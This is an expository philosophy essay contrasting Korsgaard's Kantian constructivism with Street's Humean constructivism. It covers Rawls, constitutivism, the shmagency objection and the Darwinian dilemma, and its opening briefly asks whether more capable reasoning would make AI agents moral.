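# Kantian and Humean constructivism and whether rational AI agents must be moral

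## Constructivism and its place between moral realism and anti-realism

Metaethical constructivism is a family of views on which truths about what we ought to do depend on the standpoint of agents who reason about what to do, rather than on facts independent of every such standpoint. Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street, two of its best-known defenders, disagree about whether a fully rational agent could coherently value cruelty. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who values anything at all is committed, on reflection, to respecting other people. Street thinks that a coherent agent could value cruelty and would then have reasons to be cruel. People now ask the same question about AI, because companies are building systems that reason better and better, and no one is sure what those systems will value. Good enough reasoning might make them moral if Korsgaard is right, but it would not guarantee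 this if Street is right.

The dispute belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, what makes them true if anything does, and why they bind us. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, values or would agree to. On their view, torture would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Anti-realists deny that any moral claims are true in this way. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but that there are no such facts. Expressivists think that someone who calls torture wrong is expressing an attitude against it rather than describing anything.

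In *What is Constructivism?*, Sebo (2009) defines constructivism as the view that moral claims describe something, that some of them are true, and that our evaluative attitudes make them true. Expressivists deny that moral claims describe anything, error theorists deny that any of them are true, and realists deny that our attitudes make them true.

Korsgaard and Street extend constructivism from morality to normative reasons in general. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, as an icy road counts in favour of slowing down. A driver's tiredness may explain why she failed to slow down, but it does not count in favour of maintaining her speed.

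### Rawls and the construction of justice

The political philosopher John Rawls brought the word "constructivism" into moral theory in his 1980 Dewey Lectures, "Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory", but the model goes back to his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles for their society's basic institutions. They are rational and want to do well for themselves, but they do not know their own class, race, talents or religion. A person in this "original position" cannot safely favour the rich, since she may turn out to be poor. Rawls argued that the parties would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would allow economic inequalities only if there was fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities most benefited the worst off.

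Many theories include a thought experiment about fair choice, but Rawls's is constructivist because he took the choice to explain why the chosen principles of justice are correct. He drew on the idea of "pure procedural justice", which Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, illustrates with Rawls's own example of gambling. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. There is no separate standard for who should have won. A criminal trial is different, because the defendant either did it or did not, and a well-run trial can still get the answer wrong. Rawls modelled the principles of justice on the bets, so the people choosing them are not trying to detect principles that were already correct.

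The parties construct the principles of justice but not the conception of citizens as free and equal persons, which Rawls started from when he designed the procedure. He kept the parties ignorant of their talents and social class because he already thought that these should give nobody a greater say. So someone who believes that nobles count for more than peasants has been given no reason to care what the parties would choose.

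Rawls had a practical motive for constructivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011, revised by Carla Bagnoli in 2025), he thought that appeals to an independent moral truth stall political argument, with each side accusing the other of being blind to that truth. He wanted a kind of objectivity that citizens could reach by reasoning together, with nobody having privileged access.

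Rawls later narrowed the project. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he started from the observation that a free society will always contain reasonable people with incompatible religious and moral doctrines, among which he counted Kant's moral philosophy. He argued that a public conception of justice should not rest on any one of these doctrines. His "political constructivism" therefore covers only the principles for a society's constitution and basic institutions, and it is neutral on whether an independent moral order exists. Religious moral realists and atheists who are not realists can both accept it. The later Rawls thus deliberately leaves open the question about the rational agent who values cruelty.

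### From justice to all reasons

T. M. Scanlon extended the method to right and wrong. On his view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He takes reasons as given and constructs only this part of morality from them. Southwood calls theories with a limited target like this "local", and contrasts them with "global" theories, which explain every truth about reasons, or at least about reasons for action. Korsgaard and Street are global constructivists.

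Rawls could start from freedom and equality because he was explaining only justice. A global constructivist, who wants to explain all reasons, cannot start from any reason without arguing in a circle. She needs standards of reasoning that do not presuppose reasons, and she has to get from those standards to what people have reason to do.

Korsgaard explains her version of constructivism by distinguishing two kinds of realism. Substantive realists think that moral facts exist independently of any procedure for finding them, and that a method of moral reasoning is correct when it tracks those facts. Procedural realists, including Korsgaard, think that moral questions have right answers because there are correct procedures for answering them, with no further facts behind the procedures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she objects that substantive realism doesn't explain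 the authority of moral facts. If it is simply a fact that deception is wrong, a person can still ask why that fact should govern what she does, and repeating the fact doesn't answer her. Korsgaard thinks the answer has to come from the activity of deciding what to do. There she finds Kant's categorical imperative, which tests whether the principle you act on could be a law for all rational agents.

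In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) argues that procedures are not essential to constructivism and instead offers what she calls the practical standpoint characterization. The practical standpoint is the point of view of any creature that takes some things to be good, bad or worth doing. On her view, a normative claim is true when it is entailed from within that standpoint, and Rawls's original position is only a device for working out what follows from values that liberal democrats already hold.

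Street cannot define "entailed" as "what the agent ought to conclude", because that would use the very notion she is trying to explain. Her example is a man who says that he has overriding reason to get to Rome at once, that he must buy a plane ticket to do so, and that he has no reason whatever to buy one. According to Street, either he does not really judge that he has overriding reason to get to Rome, or he does not really judge that he has no reason to buy the ticket. Someone who did not see the connection at all would not be valuing the trip. So a rule about taking the means to one's ends is part of valuing itself, and an agent's reasons are whatever follows from its values, the non-normative facts and rules of this sort. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes a similar, earlier formula of Street's, on which a judgment about agent A's reasons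 is correct if it "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons".

Southwood objects that this definition leaves out too many constructivists. David Gauthier derives morality from what it would be rational for many separate individuals to comply with, given their desires, so his theory has no single standpoint from which anything could follow. Rawls and Scanlon do not claim that the rules of reasoning are part of what valuing is. Southwood prefers to define constructivism by its order of explanation. Constructivists hold that correct reasoning explains what reasons there are, whereas most of us assume that reasoning is correct when it responds to the reasons there are. This is probably the better definition of constructivism as a whole. Street's definition fits Korsgaard and Street herself well enough, since both think that some standards come with valuing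 or acting as such. It also brings out their disagreement over whether the standpoint of a valuer, just as a valuer, has any moral content.

### The Euthyphro dilemma

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Russ Shafer-Landau, a moral realist, poses a version of this question to constructivists. If no moral constraints govern the constructivist's procedure, it could support any conclusion, and its results are arbitrary. If the procedure has moral constraints built in, such as equal respect for persons, those constraints have authority that does not come from the procedure, which looks like realism about the constraints.

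Critics have accused Rawls of smuggling moral assumptions into an argument for morality. Southwood replies that this misunderstands the project: Rawls explains particular truths about justice by a more general one, so his argument needs a moral premise. That reply is fair, but a global constructivist cannot use it.

Southwood also gives an example to show how serious the dilemma is for global views. In it, I intend to kill you and believe that the only way is to put arsenic in your coffee. Consistency seems to require that I intend to put the arsenic in, but it does not seem to follow that I have any reason to. If standards of reasoning are this thin, they appear to generate reasons from any intention, however vile. Kantians respond by counting the categorical imperative among the standards, so that the murderer is reasoning badly. Street accepts that objectionable attitudes can ground reasons.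 Southwood doubts that the categorical imperative is a requirement of rationality unless it already has reasons built into it, which would make the explanation circular, and he calls accepting the murderer's reason "hopeless".

The main constructivist reply to the dilemma is constitutivism, the strategy of deriving norms from what it is to be an agent or to act. Korsgaard compares agency with a house. A house is for shelter, so a house with no roof is defective, and we need no independent moral fact to explain why. If reasoning about what to do has similar internal standards, they are not arbitrary, since anyone who reasons is answerable to them, nor are they facts independent of all reasoning. How much this strategy can establish depends on how much the standards require. It is fairly easy to believe that a creature indifferent to the means to its ends does not really have ends, but much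 harder to believe that a creature indifferent to other people is failing as an agent. Korsgaard needs a further argument for the second claim. Southwood doubts even the more modest claim, because we can easily imagine people who flout valid requirements of reason and still have values.

Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, is less troubled by the charge of circularity. Any defence of our most basic standards of reasoning must either use those standards, and so be circular, or appeal to something else, in which case those standards were not the most basic. Realists also reach a point where explanation stops, and Shafer-Landau grants that nothing illuminating explains why certain facts are reasons. This leaves open whether the constructivists' stopping point is any less realist than his.

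Sebo offered a simpler answer in the discussion below his post. He wrote that constructivists should say we make a procedure correct by valuing it, or by valuing things it helps us get, such as knowledge and consistency. A reader objected that we would then discover norms rather than make them. But a person can discover what her own values commit her to even if those values did not exist before anyone held them, so the objection does not refute Sebo's answer. His answer suits Street better than Korsgaard, since a procedure that is correct because we value it binds only those who value it, unless every agent must value it.

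### Is constructivism a theory of its own?

Some critics think that constructivism is not a metaethical theory. If one constructivist takes the true principles to be the ones that emerge from procedure A, and another favours procedure B, this sounds like an ordinary moral disagreement. A realist or an expressivist could take either side. Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton concluded in 1992 that constructivism is best seen as "a family of substantive moral theories". Nadeem Hussain and Nishi Shah have since made the same objection, and so has David Enoch. Constructivists have also mostly not said what words like "wrong" and "reason" mean, which people expect a metaethical theory to do.

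Southwood answers with an example from cricket. Two people might disagree about whether a batsman is out when the umpire gives him out or when the bowler's appeal exceeds 100 decibels. They could well be disagreeing about what being out *is*, and two constructivists could likewise be disagreeing about what a reason is. This seems right, and it means constructivism can still be a claim about the nature of reasons.

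Constructivism may not be a new position, because someone can still ask what sort of thing the standards of correct reasoning are. If they are natural facts, such as facts about social practices, constructivism turns into naturalism, the view that normative facts are part of the natural world. If they are irreducibly normative, it turns into non-naturalism. If talk about them expresses attitudes, it turns into expressivism. Michael Ridge, whom Schwartz and Velasco quote, complains that constructivists have offered nothing "at once thoroughgoing, novel, and plausible".

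Constructivists have responded in quite different ways:

- Korsgaard rejects the demand. She thinks that the focus on meaning has distracted philosophers from the real problem, which is how anything could have authority over what we do.
- Street accepts the demand and tries to meet it. She explains normative words by the inferences a speaker has to respect in order to count as using them at all, as with the man who wants to get to Rome.
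- Schwartz and Velasco set out a formal semantics, on which a moral claim is true if idealized agents would endorse it through practical reasoning.
- James Lenman gives up the claim to independence. He uses constructivism to justify moral judgments and expressivism to explain what they are.

Whether constructivism is a middle path between realism and anti-realism depends partly on what "realism" means. Realists generally agree that moral judgments can be true and that some actions really are right or wrong. They disagree about whether realism also requires moral facts to be independent of minds. If it does not, many constructivists are realists. David Copp, for example, grounds moral truth in the moral code it would be rational for a society to choose, and he calls his view realist. If realism does require mind-independence, constructivism is "technically speaking" a kind of anti-realism,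 as Sebo puts it. Street, who holds that truth about reasons is always relative to some practical point of view, classes her own view as anti-realist, and Guardo classes it as subjectivist.

Korsgaard presents constructivism as a third option between realism and anti-realism. She argues that both sides assume a true moral judgment would have to represent something in the world, and that they disagree only about whether there is anything for it to represent. She thinks normative concepts stand for solutions to practical problems. A judgment about equity, for example, proposes a way of distributing goods, and it can be correct without picking out a property in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that many realists allow moral truths to depend on minds and some anti-realists call moral judgments true, so Korsgaard's middle ground exists partly because she defines the two sides narrowly.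 That part of the dispute looks verbal, and settling it would not determine whether morality binds every agent or only those with suitable values.

Constructivism is a sizeable minority view among philosophers. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,024 philosophers answered a question about the nature of morality, and 20.8% accepted or leaned towards constructivism (17.7% excluding those who also endorsed a rival view). The figures were 31.6% for naturalist realism, 26.6% for non-naturalism, 10.6% for expressivism and 5.3% for error theory. The question did not distinguish Kantian from Humean constructivism, so the results don't show how many constructivists side with Korsgaard and how many with Street.

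## Korsgaard's argument that every rational agent is committed to morality

Korsgaard gave her best-known defence of the Kantian view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She starts from the experience of making a decision, not from any moral claim. A dog that wants food goes and gets it. A person who wants food can notice the desire, step back from it and ask whether it really is a reason to eat. While she is asking, the strength of the desire doesn't settle the matter. Korsgaard argues that anyone in this position is already committed to valuing other people, whether she knows it or not. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

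1. A reflective agent cannot act on a desire until she has decided that it gives her a reason.
2. To decide that, she needs a principle, and it must be one she regards as her own. If someone else imposed it on her, she could still ask why she should follow it.
3. She gets such principles from her practical identities, which are the descriptions under which she values herself, such as "mother", "psychiatrist" or "Catholic".
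4. She can give up any particular identity of this kind. She cannot give up having some identity or other, because she would then have no reasons and could not act.
5. She needs an identity because of her humanity, meaning her capacity to set ends for reasons. So if she treats any identity as a source of reasons, she is treating her humanity as valuable.
6. Reasons are public, in the sense that one person's reasons have a claim on others too. So she must value humanity in other people as well as in herself.

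Rational aliens would also have "humanity" in this sense, because the word does not name a species. Korsgaard expects that they would face the same problem of finding reasons.

### From particular identities to humanity

Korsgaard thinks that obligations in general come from what an identity rules out. For example, a psychiatrist doesn't repeat what her patients tell her, and if asked why, she might just say that she is a psychiatrist. In *Self-Constitution* (2009, quoted in Cummiskey 2011), Korsgaard says that valuing yourself under a description consists in endorsing the reasons and obligations that come with it. Someone who is proud of being a psychiatrist but gossips about her patients does not value herself as a psychiatrist in this sense.

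G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher whose commentary appears in the 1996 book, thought that Korsgaard exaggerated the threat that wrongdoing poses to a person's identity. In a passage that Downing quotes, Cohen says that he could give nothing to distant people who are dying, feel bad about it, and still be himself. He might reflect, "how typical of me, to be so bloody selfish". Korsgaard accepts that small lapses need not destroy an identity. Stanford University's *Reflective deliberation*, a set of lecture notes on the book, includes her remark that "you can stop being yourself for a bit and still get back home", and the question of how many times you can insult a friend before you are a bully rather than a friend. People can also give up most of their identities, so if moral obligations are unconditional, they must come from an identity that nobody can give up.

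Korsgaard looks for that identity by asking why our other identities matter. Suppose someone says that she cares about her village and her church but not about humanity in general. Asked why these ties matter, she may say that people's lives are empty without them. This is a claim about what human beings need, not a reason that comes from her membership of the village, and it supports her attachment only if she thinks it matters whether human beings get what they need. Korsgaard uses this argument against communitarians, who think that liberals neglect people's ties to particular communities. It is persuasive against someone who gives that answer, but less so against someone who says that she loves her village and has no further reason to offer.

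O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, raises a different difficulty. Korsgaard says that we need some practical identity and that morality excludes certain ones, but most of our deliberation is about choosing between identities that morality permits. The Euthyphro dilemma applies again to this choice, which is either arbitrary or guided by standards we did not make for ourselves. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain every reason, but it leaves open whether the argument for morality succeeds, since that argument needs only one identity that everyone must accept.

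### Cohen's Mafioso

Cohen's best-known objection is about a Mafioso who doesn't care about relieving suffering or keeping promises as such, but lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires him to do something hideous and he is tempted to back out, he steels himself and does it. He has stepped back from his desires and acted on a principle that he regards as his own and that expresses the description under which he values himself. So he seems to have an obligation to do the hideous thing, just as the psychiatrist has an obligation to keep her patients' secrets. Cohen blames this result on Korsgaard's departure from Kant, whose moral law comes from reason and is therefore the same for every rational being. Korsgaard instead derives laws from people's conceptions of themselves, which vary.

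In her reply to Cohen in the same book, Korsgaard concedes that the Mafioso's obligation to his code is real. But she thinks he has a deeper obligation to stop being a Mafioso, which he has missed because he stopped reflecting too soon. If he asked why it matters that he be strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only if his humanity does. Since reasons are public, he would then have to value the humanity of his victims, which he could not do while remaining a Mafioso. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his failure as an inability to justify his conduct on universal principles. Mitchell-Yellin (2016), in *Deep Reflection*, defends Korsgaard, arguing that Cohen overstates how much she differs from Kant and overlooks the role of inadequate reflection in immoral action.

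Cohen's example already answers this, because the Mafioso's resolve has the same structure as a decent person's. Both have reflected and made a law for themselves, so that cannot be what separates them. Korsgaard needs to show that further reflection would change the Mafioso's mind, and she has only the last two steps of her argument to show it. If both steps are sound, he is confused, but if either fails, he could reflect indefinitely without finding a mistake.

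### Whether the source of value must be valuable

Korsgaard's argument for the value of humanity is often called the regress argument, because it traces the value of an end back through the conditions it depends on. Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, illustrates it with a piece of chocolate. If I decide to eat the chocolate, I treat eating it as good. It is good only because I want it. But wanting it isn't enough, since a person with gout may want red meat that will make him miserable. Eating the chocolate must also contribute to my happiness. Korsgaard, following Kant, thinks that my happiness is good only if I deserve it, which depends on my having a good will. She takes a good will to be the capacity for rational choice, properly exercised. So in treating eating the chocolate as good, I have assumed that this capacity is unconditionally good.

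But the condition of a thing's value need not be valuable. A vaccine is valuable only because a disease exists, but that doesn't make the disease valuable. Similarly, our capacity for choice might make our ends valuable without being valuable itself. Several philosophers have made this objection, and it is a good one against any argument that relies on a general rule that whatever a thing's value depends on must also be valuable.

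Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, replies that she doesn't need the general rule, because valuing a person is unlike valuing a vaccine. You show that you value a friend by treating what she cares about as worth promoting, or at least by not getting in her way. If you treat your own interests as worth pursuing, and your only reason is that they are yours, then treating them this way is already valuing yourself, and you don't have to infer that you are valuable.

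This reply deals with the vaccine, but it relies heavily on the claim that you have no reason for pursuing your interests except that they are yours. A climber may think that a mountain is worth climbing because it is beautiful and difficult. A moral realist can say that the climber is responding to the value of the climb and not conferring value on it, so Korsgaard also needs her separate arguments against realism. And even if the climber values herself in Korsgaard's sense, this may mean only that she, like the Mafioso, treats her own interests as reasons for her to act.

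### Whether an egoist can value only his own humanity

In 1996 Korsgaard agreed with her critics that consistency alone does not commit someone who values herself to valuing others. If my humanity makes my desires reasons for me, I have to admit that your humanity makes your desires reasons for you, but not that your desires are reasons for me. An egoist can accept that everyone has private reasons of this kind and conclude that people will often conflict.

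Korsgaard therefore argued that there are no private reasons, modelling her argument on Ludwig Wittgenstein's case against a private language. Suppose I name a sensation "S", and nobody else could ever learn what the word means. I say "S" whenever I feel inclined to. Nothing could count as my using the word wrongly, so it has no meaning. Korsgaard takes this to show that meaning is a relation in which one party lays down a rule and another can follow or break it, even if both parties are aspects of one person. She thinks that reasons have the same structure, and that if I can bind myself by a reason, I must be able to bind you in the same way.

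She supports this with everyday examples. If I call your name in the street and you walk on, you are ignoring me, and you will probably feel you owe me an excuse. A student and a teacher looking for a time to meet seem to be making one decision together rather than announcing the results of private calculations. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you realise that you would resent it and would think your tormentor was obliged to stop. Since you are just one person among others, you must be obliged to stop too.

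The analogy with language shows at most that other people must be able to understand my reasons, not that they must share them. Two bidders at an auction understand each other's reasons, but neither has a reason to help the other win. The tormentor case is stronger, because most of us would resent being tormented and not just dislike it. But an egoist could reply that he would hate being tormented and would fight back, without thinking that his tormentor was obliged to stop. He would be a frightening person, but it is hard to find a contradiction in his view.

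In her 2021 paper, Korsgaard answers the egoist differently. He treats humanity as a prized possession, as someone might prize her own intelligence without caring about anyone else's. Korsgaard thinks humanity is more like citizenship. If I say that I may vote because I am a citizen, and you point out that you are a citizen too, I can't reply that only my citizenship counts. She argues that when we choose an end, we claim the standing to make it count as good, and we expect others not to interfere and even to help us if we are in need. We claim this standing because we can choose rationally, so we have to grant it to everyone else who can.

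This improves on the appeal to private language, because someone who demands respect from others on the ground that he is a rational being can't easily refuse it to them. However, a citizen's right to vote comes from a constitution that already treats citizens alike. Korsgaard would have to show that merely choosing an end involves claiming a right under a similar constitution. The egoist can say that he claims no such right, and that he pursues his ends and hopes nobody will stop him without thinking that anyone owes him anything.

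A similar problem arises when Korsgaard extends the argument to other animals. Many of the interests we treat as important, such as avoiding pain, are ones we have as animals, so she concludes that we are committed to valuing all animals as ends in themselves. Kahn objects that a person might value her animal nature only as the animal nature of a rational being. Korsgaard replies that nobody could sincerely say this, because if you were about to lose your reason, you would still care whether someone tortured you afterwards. When Kahn asks his students whether they should fear torture after having their memories wiped, only a handful say yes, and he suspects that many people would care just as little about being tortured after losing their reason. This is weak evidence, since he polled only his own students and asked about memory rather than rationality. But his objection still holds, because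 consistency requires you to treat like cases alike only once you have settled what you value about yourself.

Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, raises a further doubt, which would remain even if the egoist conceded. If I promise myself that I will smile at strangers and then don't, I have broken a promise about a stranger, but I have not wronged him. Samuel worries that all our duties to others will be like this if they come from each agent's relation to herself. He suggests that agency is itself social, and that being an agent requires relations of mutual recognition with other actual people. This would bring other people in from the start, but it would also make the starting point more controversial, since an egoist may well doubt that agency requires so much. Samuel reports a near-consensus that nothing substantive follows from a conception of agency thin enough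 for everyone to accept.

### Self-constitution

In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard approaches morality by asking what makes a movement something that *I* do rather than something that happens in me. Something in my body causes me to sneeze, for example, whereas I am the cause when I apologise. According to *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer, 2017), Korsgaard thinks that an action must satisfy two principles. The hypothetical imperative requires me to take the means to my ends, and in following it I make myself a *cause*. The categorical imperative requires me to will my principle as a universal law, and in following it I make sure that the cause is *me*, not some desire that happens to be in me. Something that ignored these standards completely would not be acting. Korsgaard also argues that the hypothetical imperative cannot stand alone.

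To connect agency with universal law, Korsgaard argues against what she calls particularistic willing, which would mean acting on a reason that applied only to one occasion. Suppose I act on a craving today and this commits me to nothing, even in exactly similar circumstances tomorrow. Then I seem to be nothing more than the craving I am acting on. To be someone who chooses among desires, I need a principle that covers more than one case. Korsgaard concludes that agents must will universally, and so must follow the categorical imperative.

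The argument makes it plausible that agents need general principles, but general principles need not be moral. "Whenever I can profit safely by cheating, I will cheat" covers indefinitely many cases. Korsgaard recognized this problem in 1996, when she distinguished the categorical imperative, which requires only that one act on some law, from the moral law, which requires principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. An egoist can satisfy the categorical imperative by acting on a law that ranges over his own life. To get from the categorical imperative to the moral law, *Self-Constitution* again relies on the claim that reasons are public. The later argument therefore gives a new explanation of why agents need principles at all, but it is still open to the egoist's objection.

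### How bad action is possible

If the categorical imperative is constitutive of action, it is hard to see how anyone could break it by acting. A murder would not count as an action at all, so we could hardly blame the murderer for it.

Korsgaard answers that unifying oneself as an agent is a matter of degree. Just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a bad one, a bad action is still an action, though it does a poor job of unifying the person who performs it. To explain how this happens, she draws on Plato's *Republic*, which compares badly governed souls with badly governed cities. Honour, prudence, passing whims or a single obsession can rule a person in place of reason.

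This explains how bad action is possible, but Pauer-Studer thinks it doesn't describe wrongdoers accurately. People often do evil after careful planning, and they may be as unified as anyone else. She also thinks the answer undermines the argument it is supposed to protect, in which Korsgaard derives the categorical imperative by arguing that it is the only law a free will could have. If a person can instead govern herself by honour or prudence, then a free will can have other laws, and being an agent does not by itself commit her to morality.

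Korsgaard could reply that a standard can apply to everything of a kind even if some things of that kind fail to meet it, as the leaking house does. That seems right, so the existence of wrongdoers does not refute her. But she still has to show that an efficient, single-minded criminal is a *defective agent* and not just a bad person. We can test a house by checking whether rain comes in. The corresponding test for agents would be whether they stay unified over time and carry out their plans, and some criminals would pass it.

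Pauer-Studer proposes that the categorical imperative is constitutive of the practice of morality rather than of agency as such. A chess player who once moves a pawn sideways has made a mistake, but if she keeps doing it, her opponent will conclude that she has stopped playing chess. Likewise, a person can break moral rules and remain a moral agent, so long as she does not reject the conditions that make moral life possible. This solves the problem of bad action, but it also means that someone who never took part in the practice could be an agent without being committed to morality, which Korsgaard wanted to rule out.

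### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch, a moral realist, made the most widely discussed objection to this strategy in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). He grants, for the sake of argument, that Korsgaard is right about what agency involves. Someone could still say that she is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim of constituting itself. Even if her movements don't count as actions, she can ask why she should care about being an agent. If she has a reason to be one, that reason did not come from the standards of agency, so the constitutivist has not explained all reasons. If she has no reason to be one, it is unclear why falling short of those standards should matter to her.

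Constitutivists usually reply that agency is not optional. I can stop playing chess, but whatever I do instead will also be an action. Luca Ferrero developed this reply in 2009, pointing out that even asking whether to be an agent is an exercise of agency, because it means looking for reasons and being prepared to act on them. So anyone choosing whether to be an agent must already be one.

Enoch answered in "Shmagency Revisited" (2011). He granted that we can't escape agency, but denied that this gives its standards any authority. Someone who could not stop playing chess might still have no reason to try to win. He also argued that the challenge does not have to come from an actual shmagent, since an agent can ask whether she has reason to obey the standards she can't help using.

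The appeal to inescapability defeats the shmagent as Enoch first described her, because she cannot decline to be an agent as she might decline a game of chess. But Enoch was right to reply in 2011 that inescapability is not enough, since a person might be stuck with an aim as she might be stuck with a phobia. In demanding a reason to be an agent, however, Enoch assumes that there could be reasons that do not depend on the standpoint of agents, which constructivists deny. A constructivist can therefore refuse to give such a reason, though she should still explain how being stuck with agency differs from being stuck with a phobia.

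Schafer (2019), in *Kant*, thinks that the shmagency objection applies only to some uses of constitutivism. A constitutivist can explain norms by the nature of agency without promising to have an answer that will convince everyone who asks "why should I care?". Schafer argues that Kant made no such promise, because he thought that we learn about practical reason through our awareness of the moral law, not the other way round. This protects constitutivism as an explanation of morality for people who already recognise moral requirements, but it doesn't give the Mafioso an argument for being moral.

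Enoch's question is also separate from the question of what agents are committed to. If acting involved respecting other people, every agent would have to respect them at least to some degree, even if it had no further reason to be an agent. The egoist is therefore a greater threat than the shmagent to Korsgaard's claim that morality comes with agency, because the egoist accepts the standards of agency but denies that they include any concern for others.

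## Street's argument that reasons depend on what each agent already values

Sharon Street agrees with the egoist that an agent can meet every standard that comes with agency and still care about nobody else. She concludes that an agent's reasons depend on the values it happens to start with. Moral realists would reject this conclusion because they think everyone has reason to be kind, whatever they value, so Street also needs an argument against realism.

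### The Darwinian dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay help with help. Ancestors who thought kinship was a reason to harm someone would have left few descendants. Street thinks the influence on our moral opinions was indirect. Natural selection gave our ancestors unreflective tendencies, some of which chimpanzees seem to share, and these later shaped our considered judgments. If we had evolved like lions, among whom males often kill cubs that are not their own, our ethics would probably be very different.

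A realist has to say how natural selection's influence on our values is related to moral truths that are independent of our attitudes. If there is no relation, Street argues, we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. They might arrive, but only by luck. Our value judgments would likewise be true only by luck, so most of them would probably be false. Careful reflection wouldn't fix this, because we can test a value only against our other values, and natural selection influenced those too.

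Suppose instead that there is a relation. The realist will probably say that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors, just as spotting predators did. Street calls this the "tracking account" and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. On the rival "adaptive link account", the judgment that parents should care for their children spread because parents who made it looked after their children, and so left more of them. This account is simpler, since it does not mention moral truths, and it is also clearer. A creature that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but it is hard to see what would happen to a creature that failed to notice an irreducibly normative truth. The adaptive link account also covers cases that the tracking account cannot, such as our deep tendency to treat outsiders worse. Many of us now think this tendency is mistaken, so we can't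 explain it as the perception of a truth.

Street avoids the dilemma by holding that truths about value depend on the values we already have. Natural selection gave us many of those values, so it is no coincidence that breaking one's bones is bad and that we evolved to think so. She adds that any good causal explanation of our values that does not involve independent moral truths will raise the same problem for realists, whether or not it is Darwinian.

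Some realists defend the tracking account, as Artiga (2015) does in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies without relying on it. If pleasure is usually good, then many of our judgments are true, because natural selection led us to enjoy things like food and friendship and to think them good, even though our ancestors gained nothing from perceiving goodness as such. If pleasure is not usually good, then many of our values are mistaken, and realists should admit it. Either way, Skarsaune argues, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries that realists already had about moral knowledge.

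Street could object that we believe pleasure is good only because we evolved to believe it, so the realist is using one suspect belief to support others. That is true, but we also have to use our senses to check whether our senses are reliable. The dilemma probably does not refute realism, but it shows how much realists have to take on trust. It has no force against Korsgaard, who already agrees that value comes from valuers, so Street needs an account of what valuing involves to argue against her.

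### How an agent's values settle its reasons

Berker (2013), in *Applications in Metaethics*, sets out how Street gets from her rule about necessary means to claims about an agent's reasons, using the traveller to Rome again:

1. If someone judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and is fully aware that flying is the only way, she must also judge that she has a reason to fly.
2. If flying is the only way but she has not realised it, she still has a reason to fly by her own lights, because her own judgment sets the standard.
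3. So the judgment that she has a reason to fly withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons.
4. An agent's reasons are whatever passes this test, so she has a reason to fly.

Street also gives the example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else. A calculator would help her keep count, so she has a reason to use one, even if she has never heard of calculators. If she found one and threw it away as useless, she would be mistaken about her own reasons, and anyone who knew her values and what calculators do could correct her.

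On Street's view, Ann can want things that her own values, together with the facts, give her no reason to pursue. People can even be wrong about what they value most. Julia Driver, in a chapter of *Reading Parfit* (Kirchin, 2017), describes a medical student called Mary who works long hours because she believes that she wants above all to be productive. After a few years her life feels empty, and she realises that she wanted work she would find meaningful. Street can say that Mary was mistaken all along. But if Ann's values are consistent and she knows all the facts, there is no further question about whether grass is worth counting.

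Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, object that Ann's reason does not follow in the way Street says. One difficulty is that the calculator is useful to her but not necessary. She could count on paper, so a rule about necessary means does not apply.

Berker objects to the fourth step. Suppose I judge that Bob has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and flying is the only way. From my point of view, Bob has a reason to fly, but my judgment doesn't give him one. So if an agent's judgments about her *own* reasons give her reasons, they must have a special authority that the first three steps do not establish. Berker concludes that Street relies on a substantive assumption about what people ought to do, a kind of assumption she says she avoids. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, also argues that she needs such assumptions.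 Street can reply that the fourth step is a claim about what reasons are. We would then have to judge it partly by its implications, some of which are hard to accept.

### Caligula and the future Tuesdays

Allan Gibbard used the example of an "ideally coherent Caligula" in "Morality as Consistency in Living" (1999), his essay on the lectures behind Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*. This imagined version of the reputedly cruel Roman emperor values the suffering of others above all and makes no mistake of fact or consistency. He knows what torture is like for his victims and has no hidden sympathy that reflection could reveal.

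Street accepts that such an agent is possible and that he would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. She means that, for him, his victims' suffering really does count in favour of torturing them, not only that he thinks he has such a reason or that his desires explain his behaviour.

But the concession is only about Caligula's reasons. Other people need not have any reason to help him or leave him alone. Most of us care about his victims, so we have reason to stop him, by force if necessary, and we can call him cruel and evil without contradicting Street's view. We can't truthfully tell him that he is being inconsistent, or that he has a reason of his own to spare people. We might be able to give him one, for example by threatening to lock him up where he couldn't hurt anyone.

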